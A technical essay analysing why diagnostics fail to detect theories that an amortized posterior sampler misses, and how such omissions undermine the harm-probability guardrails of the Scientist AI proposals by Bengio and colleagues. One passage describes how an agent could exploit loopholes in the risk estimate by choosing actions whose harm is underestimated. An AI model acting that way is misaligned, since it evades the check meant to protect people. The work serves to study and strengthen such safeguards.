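For realistic hypotheses, nobody can compute the exact posterior to check a sampler against it. A developer can still compute the unnormalized weight of each hypothesis the sampler draws and, for many samplers, the probability of drawing it. Most diagnostics combine these numbers over many draws, so they leave out any hypothesis the sampler never draws. Similarly, many repairs can correct the proportions among known modes, but few can find new modes.

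### Equal weights without theory D

The importance weight of a drawn hypothesis is w(h) = R(h) / Q(h), and its average over the draws estimates Z. For an exact sampler every weight equals Z, so unequal weights reveal an error. The usual summary is the effective sample size, here as a share of the number of draws:

ESS = (average of w)² / (average of w²)

It is 100 per cent when all the weights are equal, and close to zero when a few draws have nearly all the weight.

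Suppose a sampler never draws D but draws A, B and C in the correct proportions, with probabilities 12/19, 5/19 and 2/19. The weight of A is 12 / (12/19) = 19, and so are the weights of B and C. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 100 per cent, but the estimate of Z is 19 instead of 20. An exact sampler for a problem with only these three theories would produce the same draws and the same weights, so no calculation on the draws can distinguish the two cases.

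A sampler that draws D once in a million times is hardly easier to detect than one that never draws it. Ten thousand draws have a 1 per cent chance of including D, and it takes about three million draws to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

| Estimate from 10,000 draws | Exact sampler | Sampler that nearly omits D, in 99% of runs | Same sampler, in a run with one draw of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 20 | 19 | 119 |
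| Effective sample size | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| ELBO | 2.996 | 2.944 | 2.946 |
| Probability of D after reweighting | 0.05 | 0 | 0.84 |

The estimate of Z is correct on average, but only because rare large overestimates balance many small underestimates. Almost every single run looks perfect.

A milder error can produce a lower effective sample size. The sampler that doubles the flow into the pair {C, D} still draws all four theories, but its effective sample size is 94 per cent, so ranking by this measure would put it below the sampler that has lost D.

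### Bounds from below and from above

The ELBO never exceeds log Z, so comparing ELBOs can reveal a bad sampler if a better one is available. If one training run reaches 2.996 and another 2.944, the second has a reverse KL divergence of at least 0.052, the difference between the two. If every run misses D, they all reach 2.944 and the comparison doesn't reveal the problem.

The evidence upper bound, or EUBO, averages the same logarithm over draws from the posterior:

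EUBO(Q) = Σ P(h) log [R(h) / Q(h)] = log Z + KL(P ‖ Q)

For the sampler that draws D once in a million draws, the EUBO is 3.49. Subtracting the ELBO cancels log Z and leaves 0.54, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the sampler and the posterior. A small gap would therefore show that both divergences are small. Twenty posterior draws have a 64 per cent chance of including D, whereas ten thousand draws from the sampler have a 1 per cent chance.

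But computing the EUBO requires posterior draws. If those come from an MCMC chain that has also missed D, the EUBO and ELBO both equal log 19, so the gap between them is zero even though the value is wrong.

### What the measures show when the answer is known

*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested these measures by tuning and comparing a dozen methods on twelve targets, with four random seeds and 2,000 draws per evaluation. Seven targets were standard statistical problems without a known answer, such as classifying credit risks. The other five were synthetic, with a known Z and exact samples to check the results against. Two of these were densities over small images, learned by a neural network from handwritten digits and from pictures of clothing. The samplers could evaluate the densities but did not receive the images.

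The researchers also introduced their own measure, entropic mode coverage, which is 0 if all draws fall in one mode and 1 if they spread equally over all modes. It requires a list of the modes in advance. For the images, a classifier assigned each draw to one of ten classes. The table shows some of the results for clothing images of 784 pixels each. The last column gives a distance between the sampler's draws and exact draws.

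| Method | Mode coverage | ELBO (higher is better) | EUBO (lower is better) | Sample distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single factorized Gaussian | 0.00 | −58 | 939 | 0.29 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.22 | −18 | 595 | 0.46 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.00 | −12,188 | 1,533 | 1.56 |
| Denoising diffusion sampler | 0.62 | −2,618 | 3,925 | 0.21 |
| General bridge sampler (diffusion) | 0.62 | −2,199 | 706 | 0.25 |

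The two Gaussian methods have by far the best ELBOs, although one covers a single mode and the other covers few. The EUBO should penalize missing modes, but it also ranks the single Gaussian above the denoising diffusion sampler. Blessing and colleagues explain that the comparison is unfair to samplers that take many steps. The probability that such a sampler draws a given point is hard to compute, so the bound covers whole paths, and any mismatch along the paths raises it. The EUBO therefore works best for comparing samplers of the same kind.

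On targets with several modes, the effective sample size was often close to either 0 or 1, so it was useless for measuring how severe a collapse was. Distances between sets of samples were more consistent, but they require exact samples. Good mode coverage doesn't guarantee a small sample distance. On the digits, sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.87 for coverage but had the second-worst sample distance of the twelve methods.

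Mode collapse worsened with dimension. On two-dimensional mixtures, every method except the single Gaussian drew samples from all the modes. In 50 and 200 dimensions, only the diffusion-based methods avoided collapse. On the seven statistical problems, the paper reports only the ELBO, which had already proved insensitive to missing modes. The Gaussian mixture often had the best ELBO on these problems, but we can't tell from that whether it found every mode.

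More recent benchmarks, such as the 40 Gaussians of He and colleagues and the graph posteriors in *gfnx*, also depend on known answers. They can show that a method tends to keep its modes, but not whether it has kept them on a new problem.

### Calibration on simulated cases

The simulated pairs of hypotheses and data that train neural posterior estimation can also test a sampler, because each pair's hypothesis is an exact draw from the posterior given its data. For each of many such pairs, simulation-based calibration takes, say, 99 draws from the sampler and counts how many have a lower value of some numerical quantity than the true hypothesis. For an exact sampler, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely.

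If the sampler is correct, the number of draws below the true value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so each count should come up about 10 times in 1,000 cases. Suppose the sampler always misses a mode that holds 5 per cent of the posterior probability and lies above all the others. The true value will then exceed all 99 draws in about 60 cases instead of 10, an excess that is easy to detect. A clear departure from equal frequencies shows that the sampler is wrong somewhere.

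Passing the test proves less than failing it because, as with expected coverage, a sampler that returns the prior also passes, at least when the quantity depends only on the hypothesis. The result is also an average over simulated datasets, so it may not hold for the real dataset of interest.

In particular, the test can miss theories with a low prior probability, and surprising discoveries are often theories of this kind. Suppose D has a prior probability of one in a billion, as a theory might if it takes 30 more bits to describe than its rivals. D can still reach a posterior probability of 0.05 by fitting the real data much better than they do. But the test draws its theories from the prior, so it would need about three billion simulations for a 95 per cent chance of including D at least once.

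### Tests based on the score

The score of a density is the slope of its logarithm. Since log Z is a constant, its slope is zero, and a program can compute the posterior's score from the unnormalized weights alone. The Fisher divergence compares the scores of sampler and posterior:

J(Q ‖ P) = ½ × average over Q's draws of |score of Q − score of P|²

For smooth densities that are positive everywhere, the Fisher divergence between the sampler's distribution Q and the posterior P is zero only when the two are identical. Stein discrepancies, a related family, need only the sampler's draws and the posterior's score, which in theory makes them ideal for testing a sampler when the posterior is unknown.

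*Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions* (Wenliang and Kanagawa, 2020) shows how score-based methods fail when a density has two well-separated peaks. Near one peak, the density is approximately that peak's shape multiplied by its share of the total probability. Taking the logarithm turns the share into an added constant, and taking the gradient to get the score removes that constant. The score near a peak is therefore almost the same whether the peak has half of the probability or a thousandth of it.

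In one experiment, the target had two Gaussian peaks and the sampler drew from only one. When the missing peak held half of the probability, the Fisher divergence was 0.00000006. When it held 99.9 per cent, the divergence was only 0.0000016. Wrong proportions between two peaks were just as hard to detect. The usual kind of Stein discrepancy provably can't exceed √(2J), where J is the Fisher divergence, so it misses the same errors. These tests can confirm the shape of each peak the sampler found, but not whether it missed any.

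The problem also affects discrete hypotheses. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) finds that a discrete version of the Fisher divergence is nearly constant across all mixing proportions when two Poisson distributions lie far apart. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) reports that comparing higher derivatives doesn't help either. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) shows the consequence for training by proving that, for a mixture of two regression models at a fixed noise level, the gradient for the mixing weights vanishes as the components move apart.

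Diffusion models learn scores, but *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) claims in its title that they still get the mixing proportions right. Noise may explain this. The paper writes the score of a noisy mixture as an average of the components' scores, weighted by the probability that each component produced the point. With enough noise, the peaks overlap, and the weights at points between them depend on the mixing proportions. *A Diffusive Classification Loss* cautions that training averages over all noise levels, including those where the peaks are still separate.

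Adding noise is harder when the goal is to test a posterior sampler. The score of the noisy posterior is an average over the posterior, so computing it requires solving the original problem. Wenliang and Kanagawa tried a substitute that takes less computation, which adds noise to the sampler's draws and flattens the target to match. This method was more sensitive to a missing peak but could not reliably identify the correct proportions of the peaks.

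Some omissions are harmless. In a Bayesian neural network, many modes differ only in the order of the hidden units, so leaving out the duplicates doesn't change any prediction. Leaving out theory D can change a prediction, because D differs from the other theories on whether an action is harmful.

### Correcting the proportions among known modes

Importance reweighting counts each draw in proportion to its weight. For the sampler that doubles the flow into {C, D}, the weights are 23 for A and B and 11.5 for C and D. Reweighting therefore halves the influence of C and D relative to A and B, which restores the exact posterior but reduces the effective number of draws by about 6 per cent. For the sampler without D, every draw has the same weight, 19, so reweighting changes nothing.

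Sequential Monte Carlo spreads the correction over many stages. It draws a large set of points, called particles, from a broad distribution and takes them through a series of intermediate distributions towards the target. At each stage it reweights the particles and moves them by MCMC. When the weights become too unequal, it resamples, copying particles with high weights and deleting those with low weights. Because it starts from a broad distribution, it has some chance of finding modes that a trained sampler misses.

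Resampling can also destroy modes. Blessing and colleagues found that it caused mode collapse in high dimensions, and that omitting it reduced the collapse but worsened the ELBO. Part of the reason is that the intermediate distributions can give narrow peaks much less probability than the target does. For example, a target in 50 dimensions might have two separate Gaussian peaks with equal probability, one twice as wide as the other. Raising its density to the power one half, as a typical intermediate stage roughly does, leaves the narrow peak with about 1/34,000,000 of the probability. A set of 2,000 particles will almost certainly contain none from that peak, and later stages can recover it only if an MCMC move lands there.

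A simple repair is to start an MCMC chain at each of the sampler's draws. The chains move slightly wrong hypotheses towards better ones nearby, but they rarely cross between distant modes. In Wenliang and Kanagawa's two-peak experiments, none of the four algorithms easily found the correct proportions, including two that combined interacting particles with random noise. Parallel tempering handles distant modes better, but it has to run again for every query, which gives up much of the computational saving from amortization.

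### Bringing in a missing theory

Once someone names D, one evaluation of R is enough to repair the posterior, which millions of draws from the sampler could not do. The program computes R(D) = 1, adds it to the estimated total of 19, and obtains the correct posterior probability of D, 1/20 = 0.05.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues plan to seed Scientist AI with existing human theories. The reason to do this is that if the literature describes D, the system can consider it even if its own search would never have found it. In the 2026 version, the Predictor can give a published theory more or less probability than the scientific consensus does.

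Seeding doesn't help with a theory that nobody has proposed, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. It also depends on the estimated weight. If D requires a lot of computation, its likelihood estimate may be so low that D appears negligible even after it has been evaluated. Human theories also often need to be translated into statements precise enough to assign a probability to the data, and the system could lose an essential part of the theory in translation.

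Training an ensemble is another way to add modes, because separately trained networks may miss different ones. In the earlier example with twenty training pairs, a network has a 36 per cent chance of receiving no pair from D. If five networks each train on their own pairs, the chance that none of them receives a pair from D is about 0.6 per cent. If they share the same pairs, it is still 36 per cent. Sampling from the ensemble average underweights a mode that only some networks find. If one network gives D the correct probability of 0.05 and the other four give it zero, the average is 0.01. Reweighting can correct this, because D now appears in about one draw in a hundred. Ensembles give little protection when every member faces the same obstacle, such as a region of low reward around the mode.

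Extra reasoning at run time can help if it produces new candidates. The 2025 proposal suggests training a GFlowNet to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty about a particular answer, including explanations that close a loophole an attacker is exploiting. In the 2026 design, if the Explainer proposes "D is true" and the Predictor gives it a probability of 0.000001, averaging over a thousand sets of statements will almost always leave D out. A better explanation might break D into smaller claims that the Predictor judges correctly. A large difference between the direct answer and the reasoned one would then reveal an error, even if the true posterior is unknown.

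### Can an error estimate include what the samples omit?

For errors that remain after these repairs, the 2025 paper proposes confidence intervals around the network's probabilities, but only for errors in the shape of known modes. Bengio and colleagues call the uncertainty these intervals represent "computational uncertainty", because more computation would reduce it without new data.

The restriction is necessary. Consider two problems, one with theories A, B, C and D and the other with only A, B and C. If training never visits D, both problems produce the same samples, weights and loss. An error estimator trained on that record must give the same estimate for both, even though the sampler has a total variation distance of 0.05 from the posterior in the first problem and is exact in the second. An interval wide enough for the first problem is therefore wider than necessary for the second.

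Evidence from outside the samples can help more than the samples alone. Conformal prediction, for example, widens intervals until they contain the known answers to a chosen share of test queries, such as 90 per cent. The intervals should then contain the answers to the same share of new queries of the same kind, on average. But the known answers have to come from simulations or from problems small enough to solve exactly, and the guarantee doesn't cover any particular query. If 5 per cent of the queries involve a theory missing from the samples, the intervals could fail on all of them and still meet the 90 per cent target.

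The 2026 paper shows how a system would use a bound on the Predictor's error. If the error is at most δ, an answer between l + δ and h − δ implies that the posterior probability lies between l and h. The paper leaves measuring computational uncertainty to future work. Bengio and colleagues also note that, after finite training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries, and they compare this to an established theory that fails when experiments enter a new regime. If D's posterior probability is 0.05 but the Predictor's answer is near zero, a system that assumes a δ of 0.01 would wrongly conclude that the probability is at most about 0.01.

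The 2026 paper recommends abstaining when the approximation error is large, but the estimated error stays small when the sampler misses a theory, so a rule based on that estimate wouldn't trigger. A more cautious rule would reserve some probability for theories outside the sample, regardless of the diagnostics. Developers could set the amount by running much longer searches on a random selection of past queries and recording how often these searches found an important theory that the sampler had missed. This record would still omit any theories that the longer searches also missed.

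## From sampling error to a wrong estimate of harm

A guardrail acts on a probability of harm that it computes by averaging over the theories a sampler draws. The total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the true posterior limits the absolute error of any such average, so forecasts of common events are fairly safe. But the estimated probability of a rare, severe harm may depend on a single theory, and a small absolute error can then remove most of the estimate.

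### How far a prediction can move

Let f(h) be the probability of some event if theory h is true. The exact prediction averages f over the posterior P, and the sampler's prediction averages it over Q. The difference between them is

error = Σ [Q(h) − P(h)] × f(h)

Some theories have too much probability under Q and others too little. Both distributions sum to one, so the total excess equals the total shortfall, and each equals the total variation distance. Since f(h) lies between 0 and 1, the excess can raise the prediction by at most that distance, and the shortfall can lower it by at most the same amount. Hence

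|error| ≤ TV(Q, P)

If f only varies between a lowest and a highest value, the bound shrinks to TV × (highest − lowest).

Pinsker's inequality links this bound to the KL divergence, in either direction:

TV(Q, P) ≤ √(KL / 2)

The sampler that never draws D but is otherwise correct has a reverse KL of −log 0.95, or about 0.051. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by 0.16, although the actual distance is 0.05. To guarantee an error below 0.01 using this inequality, training would have to reduce the reverse KL to 0.0002, about 250 times lower. For an error below one in a million, it would have to reach 2 × 10⁻¹².

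A single prediction has a sharper bound, because grouping all outcomes into "harm" and "no harm" can't increase the KL divergence. If the sampler estimates the probability of harm as 0.001 and its reverse KL is 0.051, the exact posterior probability of harm is at most about 0.055. But computing this bound also requires the reverse KL, which depends on the unknown log Z.

### The harm estimate without theory D

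In the four-theory example, the action has a 0.001 probability of causing harm under A, B and C, and 0.9 under D. The exact posterior predictive is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.046

Without D, the estimate is 0.001. The absolute error is 0.045, just inside the limit of 0.05, but the estimate is too low by a factor of 46. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would block the action using the exact posterior but allow it using this sampler.

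The same sampler can forecast the weather quite well. If the probability of rain is 0.7 under A, B and C and 0.2 under D, the exact forecast is 0.675 and the sampler's is 0.70. A test that averaged errors over many ordinary questions would show little wrong with it.

The accuracy argument in the 2026 Scientist AI paper has this limitation because it assumes convergence in absolute error. Bengio and colleagues use that assumption to derive a property called epistemic caution, which concerns answers close to 0 or 1. For a tolerance ρ, the Predictor fails on a query if it answers below ρ/2 when the posterior probability is above ρ, or makes the mirror-image error near 1. The posterior probability of harm here is 0.046, so missing theory D counts as a failure with ρ = 0.04 but not with ρ = 0.1. The tolerance therefore has to be about as small as the probabilities on which the guardrail acts,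 and a smaller tolerance takes more training to reach.

The guardrail in that paper withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. An absolute error of 0.045 in p changes them by 3.9 if it moves p from 0.001 to 0.046, but by only 0.18 if it moves p from 0.500 to 0.545. So a bound on the absolute error gives no useful bound on the error in log-odds when p is near zero, where such a bound matters most for a guardrail.

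### Rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts harm

Averaging is questionable even when the posterior is exact. If D is the true theory, the action causes harm with probability 0.9, and the correct average of 0.046 is a poor guide to what will happen. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (Bengio, February 2024) proposed a stricter rule, that an AI should reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it causes major harm. The correct hypothesis should be among the plausible ones, so if none predicts harm, the action is safe.

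The system applies the rule by searching for a hypothesis whose posterior probability times the probability of harm it implies exceeds a threshold. This product is 0.045 for D and 0.0006 for A. With a threshold of 0.01, D alone is enough to reject the action.

The essay considers three ways a trained network could get the posterior wrong. It could include spurious hypotheses, which mostly make the system too cautious. It could give the right hypotheses slightly wrong probabilities, which more training or confidence intervals could handle. Or it could miss a highly probable hypothesis, which Bengio calls "the really serious danger" because the system would then be confidently wrong about harm.

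Bengio's main protection, which the 2025 proposal also adopts, is to include theories people have already written down. A published theory gets a favourable prior because a bibliographic reference can identify it in few bits, while a new theory must be spelled out in full. He concludes that the system would predict harm whenever a person could have predicted it from a plausible published theory. This conclusion assumes that the network learns to give those theories enough probability.

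### The bound for independent data

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into theorems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They consider a set of theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A vote among the theories may reject the correct one's forecast, but the highest forecast of harm from any theory is at least as high as the correct theory's. The difficulty is deciding which theories are plausible enough to include.

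In the simpler version, the observations are independent draws from one true theory. The class of theories must be countable (finite, or listable as 1, 2, 3 and so on), the theories must all be distinct, and the true theory must be in the class and have a positive prior. The posterior probability of the true theory then tends to one, so after some finite number of observations it becomes the most probable theory and stays so.

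Write h* for the true theory and h̃ for the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm. Once h* is the most probable theory,

P(h*) × f(h̃) ≥ P(h̃) × f(h̃) ≥ P(h*) × f(h*)

The left inequality holds because h* has the highest posterior, and the right one because h̃ has the highest product. Dividing by P(h*) gives f(h*) ≤ f(h̃), so the harm probability under h̃ is an upper bound on the true one.

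The theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes. Each observation raises the log posterior odds of the true theory over a rival by, on average, the KL divergence between them. If D is true and fits each observation 0.05 nats better than A, it needs about 50 observations to make up A's twelvefold lead. Before then the bound can fail. If D had a posterior probability of only 0.0005, its product would be 0.00045, lower than A's 0.0006. The rule would then select A and give a bound of 0.001, although the true probability of harm was 0.9.

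### The bound for dependent data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are not independent, and the posterior may never converge on the true theory. Bengio and colleagues instead use the weaker fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

The proof considers the inverse of that posterior probability, W = 1 / P(h*). Let P_h(z) be the probability of the next observation z under theory h. After seeing z, the inverse becomes

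W′ = Σ P(h) × P_h(z) / [P(h*) × P_h*(z)], summed over all theories h

The observation comes from the true theory, so the average of W′ weights each z by P_h*(z), which cancels the same factor in the denominator. The remaining probabilities sum to at most one, so W does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a non-negative quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The paper compares W to a stock price that does not rise on average. Nobody can expect to make money on the stock, so a large increase in its price can't be too likely.

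The simplest harm bound that follows is the highest product of posterior and harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. This bound is usually too large to be useful. If δ is 0.1 and the true theory has a prior of 0.01, the product of 0.045 for D gives an upper bound of 45 on a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

A stronger version first selects a set of plausible theories. It ranks theories from highest to lowest posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

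| Theory | Posterior probability | Running total | Fraction of running total | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The bound is the highest harm probability that any theory in the set assigns. Raising α from 0.02 to 0.1 removes D from the set and lowers the bound from 0.9 to 0.001. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true theory at every time and the bound holds for every action.

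This result is strong because it holds from the first observation and does not assume that the data distribution stays the same. A positive prior is easy to assume, but the guarantee is practical only if the prior isn't tiny, because α has to be even smaller. Under the prior of the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, which halves a theory's probability with each extra bit, a theory of 1,000 bits has a prior of around 10⁻³⁰¹. To guarantee that the set contains it with 95 per cent probability, α would have to be below 10⁻³⁰². The set could then include extremely improbable theories, and one of them would probably predict disaster from almost any action.

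The assumption that the true theory is in the class matters too. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen when it fails. A fair coin produces the data, but the class contains only two coins, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The posterior then swings infinitely often between near certainty in one bias and near certainty in the other.

The set also offers some protection against tampering with the record of harm. A theory in which H means "harm occurred" and one in which H means "the sensors recorded harm" make the same predictions while the sensors work, so the data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the set very probably contains both until the recording first fails. If tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

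### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a small bandit problem with ten actions. Each action has a known list of ten random bits, and its average reward is the number of positions where both that list and a hidden ten-bit list have a one. Actual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a limit, set near the average reward expected of the best action, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejects all ten actions.

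There are only 1,024 possible hidden lists, so the program can compute the exact posterior after every reward. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail at several thresholds. For comparison, they included a guardrail that averages over the posterior and one that is given the true theory.

With low thresholds, the averaging guardrail prevented all explosions and the cheating guardrail nearly all. With a threshold of 0.1, even the cheating guardrail let many episodes end in an explosion, because small risks accumulate. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps has a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. With α near 0, the guardrail for dependent data rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as the averaging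 guardrail, sometimes slightly better or worse.

The hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees something only if α is below about 0.001. At larger values, the bound still held much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The good overall rate came from the less dangerous actions. Averaged errors have the same problem, but here it occurs even though the posterior is exact.

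The experiment therefore supports the theorems but doesn't test them with a trained sampler. The paper lists approximation error among its open problems, including how to correct conservatively for a learned predictor's mistakes. One worry is that an agent could learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. If the guardrail badly underestimates harm for one action in a thousand, it will seldom wrongly allow a randomly chosen action. But an agent that considers a thousand different actions has about a 63 per cent chance of encountering at least one whose harm is badly underestimated, and it may prefer that action if more harmful actions also tend to bring higher rewards, as they do in the bandit.

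The other open problems concern making the bounds usable. Developers would need to limit overcaution, perhaps with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. They would also need to estimate the posterior efficiently, and the paper suggests amortized inference for this. Finally, they would need a fast search for cautious theories, bounds that work with partial theories, and a way to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into a variable with a probability. In a later summary, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio stresses that the estimates converge with unlimited computing power and don't need unlimited data. That holds for the approximation to the posterior, but the bound for independent data also needs enough observations for the true theory to become the most probable.

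### What a missing theory does to the cautious bound

With an exact posterior and α = 0.02, the cautious bound for the action is 0.9. If the sampler never found D during training, the set contains only A, B and C, and the bound falls to 0.001. Missing D therefore lowers the cautious bound by a factor of 900, compared with a factor of 46 for the average. The cautious rule is safer than averaging only when the sampler includes D.

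The total variation bound has no equivalent for a maximum. Suppose D has a posterior probability of only 0.0001 and α is 0.00001. If the sampler drops D, its distribution shifts by 0.0001 in total variation and the average harm estimate changes by less than that, but the cautious bound falls from 0.9 to 0.001. The bound can rise just as abruptly, since a single spurious theory that predicts disaster can block a harmless action if its probability is slightly above the cut-off.

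Even a perfect sampler may not produce the set if it makes too few draws. A 95 per cent chance of seeing D requires about 60 draws when D's probability is 0.05, and about 3,000 when it is 0.001. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They suggest searching for cautious theories directly, for example by sampling at a low temperature, which favours the highest-scoring theories. A search that scores theories by posterior times harm would find D sooner than ordinary sampling, if the network can propose D.

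### A coverage condition

One condition on the sampler is enough to keep both kinds of guardrail useful. There must be a fixed fraction c, greater than zero, such that

Q(h) ≥ c × P(h) for every theory h

If this holds, the sampler's average estimate of the probability of harm is at least c times the exact probability. To keep the exact probability below 0.01, a guardrail can therefore use a threshold of 0.01 × c.

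The cautious bound also still holds. The proof for dependent data needs only that the true theory's posterior probability stays above δ times its prior. Under the coverage condition, the theory's probability under the sampler then stays above c × δ × prior. If α is smaller than this, the set built from the sampler's probabilities contains the true theory whenever the original guarantee holds. The coverage condition must hold after every update to the data, and the program must find every theory above the new cut-off.

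A sampler can satisfy the coverage condition and still make large errors of other kinds. For example, a sampler that takes half of its draws from the exact posterior and returns theory A for the other half satisfies the condition with c = 0.5.

| | Exact sampler | Sampler without D | Sampler that overdraws A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of D | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Largest possible c | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
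| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.051 | 0.092 |
| Average harm estimate | 0.046 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| Cautious bound with α = 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.9 |

The sampler without D scores better than the other faulty sampler on total variation distance and reverse KL, but it is much worse for the guardrail because it lets the action through under either rule.

Reverse KL doesn't control coverage, and neither does on-policy trajectory balance, which gives the forward policy the same average gradient up to a constant factor. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* extends this equivalence from discrete hypotheses to continuous ones, so samplers over continuous hypotheses have the same limitation as samplers over graphs or text.

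Forward KL comes closer to coverage. It averages log [P(h) / Q(h)] over the posterior, whereas coverage limits the largest value of the same logarithm to log (1/c). Limiting the average gives some protection to theories with a substantial posterior probability. If the forward KL is at most 0.05, Q must assign theory D a probability of at least 0.008, about a sixth of the correct value. But Q could understate a posterior probability of 0.001 by a factor of 10²² within the same limit.

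With off-policy trajectory balance, the protection depends on how often training samples D. If the average loss is 0.01 and a quarter of training trajectories lead to D, the squared log error on D's trajectory is at most 0.04. With an accurate Z_θ, D then has at least 82 per cent of its correct probability. If only one training trajectory in a million leads to D, the squared error could be as high as 10,000 with the same average loss, so the loss gives no useful bound on D's probability.

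A limit on the loss for every trajectory does guarantee coverage. Under Lei and colleagues' bound, if the loss never exceeds 0.01, the program samples every hypothesis with at least 82 per cent of its posterior probability. But a developer can measure the loss only on the trajectories the program visits. Da Silva and colleagues' limits on excess flow don't solve this problem. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* points out that these limits apply to a balanced network disturbed in a specified way, not to every network with a given average loss.

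A developer could enforce a weak form of coverage by taking a small share of draws, say 1 per cent, from the prior. The sampler then draws every theory with at least 1 per cent of its prior probability. This helps if the data have not changed a theory's probability much. If D has risen from a prior of one in a billion to a posterior of 0.05, the guaranteed fraction c is only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### When cautious thresholds absorb the error

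In both Scientist AI papers, Bengio and colleagues propose cautious thresholds and confidence intervals to deal with approximation error. These measures work well when the sampler has found the dangerous theory but given it too little probability. In the example, the harm estimate reaches the threshold of 0.01 when the sampler gives D a probability of 0.01, so the guardrail still blocks the action if the sampler underweights D by a factor of almost five. Lowering the threshold to 0.002 raises this factor to about 45, but the guardrail then also blocks other actions whose true risk lies between 0.002 and 0.01.

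If D is missing altogether, no threshold can separate the dangerous action from a harmless one. Suppose a second, harmless action has a 0.001 probability of harm under all four theories. The sampler without D estimates 0.001 for both actions, so any threshold that blocks one also blocks the other.

An additive margin has the same limitation. A guardrail would have to add at least 0.045 to every estimate to cover the error, and with a threshold of 0.01 it would then never approve anything. A margin small enough to let the harmless action through is too small to stop the dangerous one. Blocking everything may be acceptable for a few very dangerous kinds of action when doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues note that their 2026 framework assumes withholding is the conservative choice, and that cases where withholding carries its own risk need separate analysis.

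Intervals can help if they come from a source that covers D. In the earlier ensemble of five networks, where only one finds D, the harm estimate is 0.046 from that network and 0.001 from each of the other four. The average is almost exactly 0.01, just short of the threshold, but the highest estimate is well above it and would block the action.

A mathematical proof could protect against a hypothesis that no sampler has found. Bengio discusses a proposal by his collaborator David Dalrymple to explore using a neural network to prove that no hypothesis's posterior multiplied by its harm exceeds the threshold. One such method, branch and bound, divides the hypotheses into groups and computes an upper limit on this product for each group. It discards a group if the limit is below the threshold and otherwise divides it further.

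A missing theory doesn't make this method less cautious, because dividing by the total weight found so far, 19, instead of the true 20, makes every posterior probability slightly too high. For D, the product would be 0.047 instead of 0.045. It is hard to find limits on prior, likelihood and harm that are tight enough to exclude large groups of theories at once. Without them, the program would have to examine the theories almost one by one, as a blind search does.

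## The 2026 safety argument for a predictor that has not converged

A guardrail that lacks a theory can approve an action that the theory would have ruled out. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, even if it stops well short of the posterior. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) outlines the reasoning. A network with random weights has no coherent goals, and the posterior has no preferences about how the world turns out. The remaining step is to show that the network doesn't acquire goals as training moves it from one to the other.

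### What convergence would give

The paper's appendix gives a simpler argument for readers who doubt that one. If the Predictor's answers approach the posterior, the guardrail's decisions approach those of an ideal guardrail that uses the exact posterior. If the ideal guardrail keeps the risk of harm acceptably low, so does the trained guardrail in the limit.

The ideal guardrail might not keep the overall risk of harm low, because it checks each prediction separately and small risks accumulate. If increases in the log-odds of harm added up, 10,000 predictions that each raised them by 0.001 would raise them by 10 in total and multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate condition, which developers would have to establish for each deployment. Another, more technical gap arises when the exact harm estimate for a prediction equals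 the guardrail's threshold. A Predictor's estimate could approach the threshold from below forever without reaching it, so the Predictor would always release a prediction that the ideal guardrail withholds.

The paper assumes the convergence itself. Write Q_t for the Predictor after t training steps and P for the posterior. The assumption is that some margin δ_t shrinks to zero while

share of queries with |Q_t(y | x) − P(y | x)| > δ_t → 0

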